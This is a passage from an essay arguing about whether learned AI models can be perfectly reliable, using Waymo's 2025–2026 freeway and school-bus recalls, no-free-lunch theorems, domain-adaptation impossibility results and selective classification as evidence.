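Developers can also restrict where the model is used. This is the strongest reply to premise 1 because it can make the premise false even when the wider world has endlessly many kinds of cases. If a sorting machine handles only the 1,000 parts in a factory's catalog, and its developers train and test it on every part in every position that matters, the training data includes every kind of case the machine will face. The same is true of the model that adds two single-digit numbers.

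The restriction has to hold in practice, though. Even if the catalog is closed, a glove or a broken part may eventually land on the conveyor belt. The factory can reduce this risk with a physical barrier, such as a chute that only the right shapes fit through. A city street has no such barrier. Restricting a car to dry days and one district makes the missing mass smaller by removing many kinds of situation, but nobody can show that it is zero, because the district still has animals, roadworks and people who behave oddly.

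### A world that changes after training

The calculations so far all assume a fixed distribution, so the gaps they describe are sampling gaps, which occur because a finite dataset happens to leave out things that were already possible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows that these gaps can cause language models to state falsehoods even in an unchanging world with perfect training data.

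Changes after training also create gaps in the data. No amount of driving data collected before electric scooters existed could have included one, and a Good–Turing estimate from that data would not have accounted for them. The same can happen in the world of 1,000 equally likely kinds, even to a model that has seen them all. If a new kind appears after training and makes up one case in 10,000, the model has a 95 percent chance of meeting it within about 30,000 cases. Change can also alter the right answer for a familiar input, which missing mass does not count because no kind is missing.

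More data from the same source reduces sampling gaps, but a model can learn about a change only from data collected after it happens. Even if a developer keeps collecting data, the model will be out of date until the developer notices the change and retrains it.

### Where the premises hold

In open domains such as streets, hospitals and conversation, the training data will always miss some situations, because there are too many kinds to cover and new ones keep appearing. This premise (Premise 1) fails in small closed domains, where developers can cover every kind of case and keep everything else out.

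Premise 2 also depends on how much the model is used. If N is much smaller than 1/M, the model will probably never encounter an unseen kind. A classifier with a missing mass of one in a million that reads 10,000 X-rays before it is replaced has a 99 percent chance of never encountering one. It would be wrong to predict that an unseen kind "will occur" for that classifier, although its developers could not easily prove that its missing mass was so low. For a widely used system in an open domain, the premise is close to certain.

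## Driverless cars as a test of the argument

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads the US market for driverless taxis. Its taxis are widely used and operate in an open domain, so the first two premises should hold for them, and regulators make many of their failures public. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. But in November 2026, California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

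### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19, according to the recall notice Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

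On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes under active construction. A passenger on a ride that month told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car then sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On May 19, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of which could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel.

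For a driverless car, a recall can mean just a software update. According to the recall notice, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down whenever they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

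The problem came back on November 5, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

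California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, though *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

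Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had already finished the update for this recall on November 6.

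### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one cause of Waymo's violations to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car that had stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of buses, so the car drove past the stop sign.

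Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17, 2025 and decided on a formal recall in December, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by early December, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By mid-January it had counted 24, including one on January 12, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

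Extra training material did not solve the problem either. Koopman cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained model handles everything from sensor readings to driving decisions. Engineers can get sophisticated behavior from such a model with less work, but if it learns an unwanted behavior, they can't easily tell which new examples would remove it.

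In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the correction was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is some evidence of progress, but the period included summer vacation, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman points out that school buses in many places have no enforcement cameras, so he expects the known cases to be a small part of the total.

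### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
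| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The 95 percent reduction in the last row is the difference between about 3 crashes and the about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator of driverless cars. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo's researchers adjusted it to reflect the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. They also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. They made no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag,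 and the reduction in those is also 82 percent, so the finding of a reduction does not depend on the correction.

Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but it identifies the federal reports it used so that others can repeat the analysis. NPR notes that the technology news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI independently examined earlier data and supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which shows Waymo's crash rate per mile falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

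The comparison reveals little about the failures described above. The human benchmark excludes freeways. A crash counts only if something touches the Waymo car, so passing a school bus or driving through roadworks without hitting anything isn't counted. The distance driven is also too short for a firm conclusion about deaths, which would take about 300 million miles even without a single death. Still, the reduction in injuries is large, and none of these gaps is a reason to doubt that it is real.

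### Safer on average, with different failures

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with Waymo's 15. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo. An average combines all types of crash, so it can improve while one kind of failure gets worse.

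Suppose a fleet avoided 90 percent of the injury crashes that people have but added a kind that people never have, at a rate of 0.29 per million miles. Its total would be 0.67 per million miles, the same as Waymo's, and it would still be 82 percent safer than people. There is no sign in Waymo's data that its crashes divide up this way, but the example shows that a fleet can have a good average and still fail in ways that would be bizarre for a human driver.

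People crash because they are tired, drunk, distracted or in a hurry. Software has none of these problems, but it has weaknesses of its own. Many people illegally pass school buses, and of the six vehicles that passed the same stopped bus in Austin on January 12, investigators identify only one as a Waymo. But few people would stop properly for a bus, decide they were in its way, and then drive past its stop sign to make room.

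Whether such a fleet is reliable depends on the standard people hold it to. Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets, but they repeatedly failed the stricter standard of staying out of closed lanes. California's DMV applied the stricter standard on freeways and left the city service alone, which is a reasonable way to use both kinds of evidence. It also narrowed the conditions under which the cars operate, as a factory does when it keeps unexpected objects off a conveyor belt.

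### When a whole fleet fails together

Several of the incidents involved more than one car. Seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area on May 18, and three entered the same closure on November 5. This is to be expected of cars that run the same software. According to NHTSA's recall notices, 100 percent of the affected vehicles had the defect.

Suppose the software misreads one closure in a thousand. If each car's errors were independent, three cars arriving at the same closure would all misread it one time in a billion. If the error instead depends on how workers have laid out the cones, and all three cars get the same view of them, they would all misread it one time in a thousand. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, each misread closure sends all three cars toward the road crew.

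Several human drivers can also make the same mistake, for example when a sign is confusing. But they differ in experience and caution, and a driver who sees someone else make a mistake can choose not to repeat it.

Shared software also makes repairs fast. In June, Waymo updated every affected vehicle within two weeks, and no one could retrain thousands of human drivers in that time. But shared software spreads new faults just as fast. The release that caused the cars to drive on past school buses reached the fleet in much the same way as the correction did.

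### Were these situations new?

Roadworks in general were very unlikely to be new, in the sense defined earlier, to cars that had driven so many miles on city streets, but particular closures may have been. The cars had been carrying passengers on freeways for only about half a year, and a gap between cones looks different at freeway speed, with traffic merging on both sides.

The June recall notice doesn't specify how many of the seven cars in May failed to recognize the construction zones and how many recognized them but gave priority to avoiding something else. In the first case, the layout of signs and cones may have been too unlike anything in the software's training data. In the second, the software recognized roadworks well enough but ranked the dangers wrongly. More pictures of cones would not correct that, but examples in which a closure conflicts with another hazard might. Such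 a conflict could itself be a new combination of familiar parts. The notice also doesn't specify whether the software learned its ranking or engineers wrote it.

Floods are a clearer example of a hazard that the software detected and then mishandled. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that, on higher-speed roads, detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross and slowed down but did not stop.

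New situations are least convincing as an explanation for the school bus fault that led to the 2025 recall. According to the recall notice, the fault appeared only with the August software release, although the feature for making way for buses was older. The software had changed while the buses had stayed the same, so the remedy was to test each new release on ordinary school buses rather than search for rarer situations. This case exactly fits Pan and colleagues' rule that a change to a model invalidates earlier evidence of its reliability. The violations after November 2025 need another explanation, which NHTSA is still looking for.

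The officer who disappeared from view is the most likely example of a truly new situation. Officers, hand signals and obstructed views are all familiar, but a driver rarely has to remember an instruction from someone who is no longer visible and decide whether it still applies. The traffic break on Interstate 280 may be another example, since patrol cars seldom hold back all the traffic on a freeway. Waymo has called the early November episodes "largely isolated incidents", which fits the idea that such situations are rare, but the DMV has described a recurring problem.

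Koopman's broad definition of an edge case would cover all of these failures. Judging by the stated causes, however, novelty probably accounts for some of them, while faulty priorities and a software change account for others.

There are two plausible explanations for why the freeway problem returned after the June update. Closures may come in so many forms that fixing the ones already seen leaves most of the rest unfixed, which is the heavy-tail problem again. Or the update may never have corrected the underlying fault. It is impossible to tell from the number of incidents which explanation is right, or even whether the update helped, without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it. Waymo had also expanded its freeway service in the meantime, which would produce more incidents even at a lower rate.

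In either case, the cars were not perfectly reliable on the inputs they received. They are therefore good evidence for the argument's conclusion but weaker evidence for its explanation, because some of the failures would have happened even if the training data had left nothing out.

### Remote assistants

A Waymo car can contact a person when its software has low confidence about what to do. Koopman regards current robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, in which the computer does most of the driving and remote assistants supply common sense when the computer lacks it. He disagrees with companies that present the assistants' input as optional advice, because an assistant may have to decide something as critical as whether a traffic light is red. He thinks robotaxis are not yet viable without such help, except under very restricted conditions, and he expects this to remain true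 for a long time.

If a person stepped in, a driverless service could respond correctly to a situation its software had never learned to handle, which changes what the argument has to show. Koopman sets four conditions for this kind of human help to work safely.

A driverless car has to recognize when it needs remote help. He considers this a huge technical challenge, because learned models tend to be overconfident in cases they were not trained for. If a car drives into a construction zone at speed, its software did not register enough uncertainty to stop. Waymo's changes in June allowed more remote assistance for cars in freeway construction zones, but this helps only after a car has detected that it is in one.

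The assistant has to understand the situation, which can require more than a live picture. If someone is lying on the road, the assistant may need to look back to see whether the car struck the person or the person tripped. A "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier could also matter.

The remote assistant also needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Working out what is happening may take tens of seconds, while the traffic keeps moving. If company policy forbids assistants from moving a car remotely, a correct diagnosis may not be enough.

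Finally, the service has to allow for assistants' mistakes, since the software often can't catch them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes such a mistake in the Austin incident of January 12. The car stopped for the bus and sent a message asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software was right to ask for help, but following the answer made the outcome worse. Koopman calls for assistants to be trained, qualified and monitored to keep such errors rare.

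He argues that every incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. This is nearly true by definition, since any confident mistake can count as a failure to ask for help. The checklist is still useful because each condition calls for a different repair. Better cameras, for example, would not stop an assistant from misreading a clear picture.

A company can employ far fewer assistants than it has cars only if the cars need help at different times. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needed one minute of help every two hours, about eight assistants would be busy at once on average, so a staff of 20 would usually be enough. But if a power cut switched off the city's traffic lights and all 1,000 cars needed help at the same time, those 20 people would take 50 minutes to help every car once.

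CBS News reports that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. Each request for help in such an event may be easy to handle. Most drivers know what to do at a dark traffic light, and an assistant could deal with one in moments. Koopman wants companies to plan for surges in these requests, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before their fleets experience one.

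## Why no learning method is right about every unseen case

The third premise of the argument is that a model will be wrong in some of the situations its training data left out. This premise draws on a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it always has. This is induction, which extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones, and Hume asked what justifies it. Logic can't justify it, because a pattern could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't either, because "induction has worked so far, so it will keep working" is itself an induction. Learning methods face the same problem, since they extend patterns from training examples to new cases.

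### Eight bowls of oatmeal

A small example can express Hume's doubt in numbers. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either always tasty or never tasty. In a variant of this example, a learning method has the answers for five kinds. The three hot ones were tasty and the two cold ones were not. It must predict the other three, one hot and two cold.

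There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the three unseen kinds, and all eight fit the data perfectly. The table compares a method that continues the pattern (hot is tasty, cold is not) with one that predicts the opposite.

| True labels of the unseen hot, cold and cold bowls | Correct if the method continues the pattern | Correct if it predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasty, tasty, tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty, tasty, not | 2 | 1 |
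| Tasty, not, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Tasty, not, not | 3 | 0 |
| Not, tasty, tasty | 0 | 3 |
| Not, tasty, not | 1 | 2 |
| Not, not, tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Not, not, not | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Every other method also averages 1.5 correct predictions out of three, because any prediction about an unseen bowl is correct under four of the eight labelings. A method's three predictions are all correct under only one labeling. With 20 unseen kinds instead of three, its predictions would all be correct under only one labeling in about a million.

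For any learning method, there are far more possible worlds in which it is wrong about some unseen cases than worlds in which it is right about all of them. This doesn't settle whether the method is wrong in the actual world, which premise 3 depends on.

### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result, one of a family that researchers call the no-free-lunch theorems. It concerns off-training-set error, which is a method's expected error on inputs that were not in its training data. Take any two learning methods, A and B, and any training data d. If every possible relation between inputs and right answers gets equal weight, then

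E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

The no free lunch theorem holds when error is measured as the share of wrong answers on unseen cases, but not necessarily for other ways of scoring mistakes. It implies that if learning method A beats method B in some possible worlds, B must beat A by the same total amount in the others.

Developers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that keeping the worst, or anti-cross-validation, does equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible worlds. In a later chapter, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation, but notes that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that makes it a bad idea.

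The chapter also gives a formula for how well a method does. It multiplies two lists of numbers, one describing how the method behaves in each possible world and the other giving the probability of each world. The more closely the two lists align, the better the method does, so on this view no method is good regardless of which worlds are probable.

### The objection that our world has structure

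Giving every world equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labelings of the unseen bowls are equally likely, the next unseen hot kind has a 50 percent chance of being tasty, even after a million other hot kinds have been tasty. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter identify this assumption as the problem with the theorem, because it means training data provide no evidence about unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier critique by Rao and colleagues, who called such a world "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

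The no free lunch theorem averages over every possible way of labeling the cases, and most of these labelings have little or no pattern. One way to measure pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 cases "yes" or "no" but fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one labeling in a thousand has such a program. Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks' built-in preferences suit it well.

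Test results support the assumptions that learning methods make about unseen cases. If coin flips decided the right answers, a classifier would have about one chance in 65 quadrillion of getting at least 90 out of 100 test cases right, and classifiers do this routinely. Hume's objection to induction still applies, because the pattern could stop after the test.

With even moderate confidence in a pattern, methods no longer do equally well on average. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that heat alone decides whether oatmeal is tasty, and the other 10 percent is spread evenly over the eight labelings. The method that continues the pattern then averages 2.85 correct predictions out of three, and the method that predicts the opposite averages 0.15. But the better method still has about a 9 percent chance of making at least one mistake. Structure explains why models are usually right about unseen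 cases, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will be.

In reply to the objection, Wolpert grants that the world may well have structure but argues that this alone doesn't favor any particular method. The structure has to suit the method, and averaged over every kind of structure the world might have, all methods tie again. He never claimed that they do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average gives equal weight to every kind of structure, and that these weights need a justification just as much as the original ones did. Wolpert does need to justify the weights, as they say, but he is right that "the world has patterns" is too vague to show that a given X-ray classifier has found the right ones.

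### A proof that needs no average

For any method that works from data alone, there is some world in which it does badly and another method does well. This claim is weaker, but it requires no assumption about how likely each world is, so the dispute over weights doesn't affect it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step. Running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction produces such a sequence. The sequence still follows an exact rule, so a second program could predict all of it.

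Something similar can happen outside mathematics when a model predicts something that can react to the prediction. If a person is shown a model's prediction of which of two doors they will use, and wants to prove it wrong, they can take the other one. More training data doesn't help, because the right answer depends on the model's output. X-rays don't react to predictions, so Putnam's proof gives no reason to expect a classifier to misread them.

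### Justification relative to assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems also rest on a misleading picture of learning methods as procedures that turn data directly into predictions. Besides data, many standard methods need assumptions from the user, such as a set of candidate rules or a judgment of how probable each rule is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call these assumptions, rather than the trained system, the model. In their view, a method is justified if it does as well as possible relative to the assumptions it receives.

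Bayesian learning is the clearest case. The user states how probable each candidate rule is, and the method updates these probabilities as data arrive, then gives the answers they make most likely. A method that gave the least likely answers would be worse, judged by the user's own probabilities. The same reasoning explains what is wrong with anti-cross-validation.

Strong assumptions can make premise 3 false. Suppose the correct rule is one of 1,000 rules on a list. For each new input, a method predicts by majority vote among the rules that have been right so far, and someone then reveals the correct answer. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the method can make at most nine mistakes, however many inputs it receives.

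However, the method can go on making mistakes forever if the correct rule isn't on the list or if the method never learns the correct answers. Most guarantees in learning theory are also weaker than this one, ensuring only an error rate close to the best that any rule on the list could achieve, which may be well above zero.

Hume's problem then becomes a question about where the assumptions come from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought Hume was wrong to suppose that all inductions rest on the single principle that nature is uniform. In Sober's view, each induction rests on its own assumption. For instance, a hospital that adopts an X-ray classifier might assume that its scanner produces pictures like those in the training data. An engineer can investigate that assumption, unlike the uniformity of nature. The investigation will rest on further assumptions,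 and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this regress has no obvious end, but engineers can still make progress on a specific question about a scanner.

### How worst-case proofs overreach

These theorems do not prove that real models must fail. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows how a similar argument went wrong. Earlier that year, van Rooij and colleagues had claimed to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing time it needs grows beyond what is practical.

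In their proof, they supposed that a method could learn from examples of how people behave in various situations and then predict human behavior better than chance. They argued that such a method could also solve a problem known to be intractable. The problem is to decide, from samples of inputs and outputs, whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does much better than guessing.

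Guerzhoy objects that the method only had to work on human behavior, whereas the proof applies it to samples of almost any kind. Human behavior has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. A method could exploit this structure and still be useless on the samples in the intractable problem.

He also shows that the proof would rule out learning that is known to be possible. Every step still works if "human behavior" is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", and the conclusion is then that no practical method can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done for years. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

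Some tasks are unlearnable. Guerzhoy gives the example of predicting the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret one-time pad, a list of random digits used only once. He claims only that this proof does not show human-like AI to be impossible.

The same mistake is easy to make with the no-free-lunch theorems. They show that each method fails on some possible task, but premise 3 is about the task a model actually has. Inferring premise 3 from the theorems therefore also requires evidence about that task.

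### When a model moves somewhere new

Distribution shift makes the gap between data and task easier to study. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what has to stay the same for a method to succeed in a new setting. The method has labeled cases from the old setting but only unlabeled ones from the new, like a classifier that arrives at a hospital with plenty of X-rays and no diagnoses. They examined three common assumptions:

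- **Same answers:** the right answer for any given input is the same in both settings. This is the covariate shift assumption.
- **Similar inputs:** the two sets of inputs look alike, as far as the rules the method can choose from are able to tell them apart.
- **A shared rule:** at least one of those rules has a low error rate in both settings.

| Assumptions that hold | Enough to guarantee success? |
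|---|---|
| Same answers and similar inputs | No |
| Same answers and a shared rule | No |
| Similar inputs and a shared rule | Yes |

When no learning method can guarantee success in a new setting, the failure can be severe. For any method and any amount of data, there is a version of the setting in which the method has at least a 50 percent chance of being wrong about at least half the cases. When success can be guaranteed, it means an error rate close to that of the best available rule, so the method may still make errors.

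One of their constructions, slightly simplified, uses twelve points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The old hospital's patients are all healthy and at odd-numbered points, while the new hospital's are all at even-numbered points. The method may choose any rule that labels everyone below a single cutoff ill and everyone else healthy.

The inputs are similar, because any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points. The same-answers assumption also holds, because no point occurs at both hospitals, so no point can have different answers at the two. But the data fit two possible worlds, one where the new patients are all healthy and one where they are all ill. The method receives the same data in both. If it labels four of the six new points healthy, it makes two errors in the first world and four in the second. However it labels the points, its errors across the two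 worlds add up to six, so in one of them it must be wrong about at least half of the new patients.

In the world where the new patients are ill, no single cutoff works for both hospitals, and even the best one has error rates that add up to 83 percent. A developer can't check for this without diagnoses from the new hospital. A single diagnosis would be enough to tell these two worlds apart. Real settings differ in more ways than this, but the example shows why a few labeled cases from the new setting can be more useful than many from the old one.

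The other insufficient pair can fail when, for example, the new patients all come from a group that made up 1 percent of the old hospital's patients. Two rules that differ only on that group have almost the same error rate on the old data, but they disagree about every new patient. One of them may work well at both hospitals, but the method can't determine which one.

A popular way to handle new situations is to give more weight to training cases that resemble them. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with identical training data and identical new inputs. With enough data, reweighting cuts the error rate from 100 percent to almost zero in the first task and raises it from almost zero to 100 percent in the second. Reweighting can therefore help, but no one can tell from the training data when it will.

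A method can fail even when it is given the right answer for every possible input. Redko and colleagues describe a case with three points in a row, where the outer two represent ill patients and the middle one represents healthy patients. A rule that makes a single cut can classify either neighboring pair correctly, but not all three points. If the new hospital's patients all come from one neighboring pair, some cut is perfect for them, but a method with no data on which pair it is may choose the wrong cut and misdiagnose half of them. Unlabeled X-rays from the new hospital would help, but more labeled cases from the old one would not.

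In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases a method needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of these can be unlabeled cases from the new setting, which are often easy to collect. In *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018), Pagnoni and colleagues argue that people have interpreted one well-known hardness result too pessimistically, because its proof doesn't apply to tasks that a method could learn efficiently if the inputs had not changed, which are the tasks that matter in practice.

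### Models that tie on every test

The two worlds in the hospital example have a counterpart in ordinary model development, called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour and colleagues pointed out that models with equally good test results can behave differently once they are in use. Corso and colleagues blamed underspecification for the weak links between their reliability scores.

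*What Do Learned Models Measure?* gives a recent, simple example. Žliobaitė trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from a pollution monitor's readings, with each model using a different but overlapping set of sensors. Both were trained on an early stretch of the data and tested on a later one, after a gap during which the sensors' behavior could drift. The models were interchangeable by the usual standards, with similar errors on both stretches, similar calibration, and similar losses of accuracy when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs.

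But their estimates differed, and the size and direction of the difference depended on the true temperature. Random noise would not produce this pattern. This is a single dataset, and Žliobaitė chose the sensors to illustrate the point, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Such disagreement shows that models can be wrong on unseen cases more directly than the no-free-lunch theorems do, because it requires no assumption about possible worlds. Two classifiers that are each 99 percent accurate on a test distribution can disagree on at most 2 percent of cases from it, but they could disagree on every case from outside it.

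This still doesn't show that any particular model will make a mistake. One of the tied models might be right about everything, but the developer can't identify it using the tests on which they tied.

### Solving problems that nobody had solved

The best evidence against a pessimistic reading of premise 3 comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement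 that they have "full confidence" in it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

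That September, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company wrote out its results fully in Lean.

No training data contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. Models can therefore succeed on some new problems and produce results that people have not already worked out.

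The proofs are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. The axioms and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct, whereas the five known kinds of oatmeal don't determine whether a sixth is tasty. A problem may not even count as new, in the sense used here, if a model can settle it from what it has learned, even with a great deal of work. The hard part is searching for a proof. Another of Wolpert's theorems is that no search method beats picking at random when averaged over all possible search problems. Claude's success is evidence that the problems mathematicians pose are far from a random selection, and that its way of searching suits at least some of them.

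A model family that succeeds on some unseen problems can fail on others, and it can make progress on a problem without solving it. In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, but did not prove it. According to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), the model raised the share of zeros proven to be on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent, a large advance, but the technique it used cannot reach 100 percent.

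A proof search also needs to succeed only once, since Lean rejects failed attempts. The Riemann proof is evidence of high pass@k, whereas perfect reliability requires pass^k to stay at 100 percent for every k. Leading models released in the same year still sometimes miscounted coffee mugs.

A model can be very good at new cases and still satisfy premise 3, because small chances of error add up over many cases, as they do over an agent's steps. The premise is false only if the model is right about every new case it meets. The theorems don't rule that out for a particular model and task, but they show that training data can't guarantee it without assumptions about the cases the data left out.

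## Whether declining to answer can make a model error-free

A model that abstains whenever it might be wrong would be perfectly reliable on the inputs it answers, even if it kept meeting situations where its training did not determine the answer. The argument against perfect reliability rules out such a model only with the added premise that the model will sometimes answer when it should have abstained. Whether that premise is true depends on what the developer can safely assume about the task and how many unanswered cases users will accept.

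### Reliable and useful programs

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied programs that output "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They called a learning method reliable if the program it produces never outputs a wrong "yes" or "no" on any input. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this standard, so they also required the method to be useful, meaning that, with high probability, the program outputs "I don't know" on only a small share of cases.

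They require a model to be reliable on every input, but useful only on inputs from the training distribution. One of their examples is a program that learns who counts as a dependent under US tax law. It might decline to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died. The program is still useful because such relatives are so rare. If a distribution shift made them common, the program would still never be wrong, but it would seldom answer.

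El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, put numbers on this trade-off. A selective classifier has one part that produces an answer and another that decides whether to release it. Two quantities describe its performance:

coverage = P(it answers)

selective risk = P(it answers and is wrong) / P(it answers)

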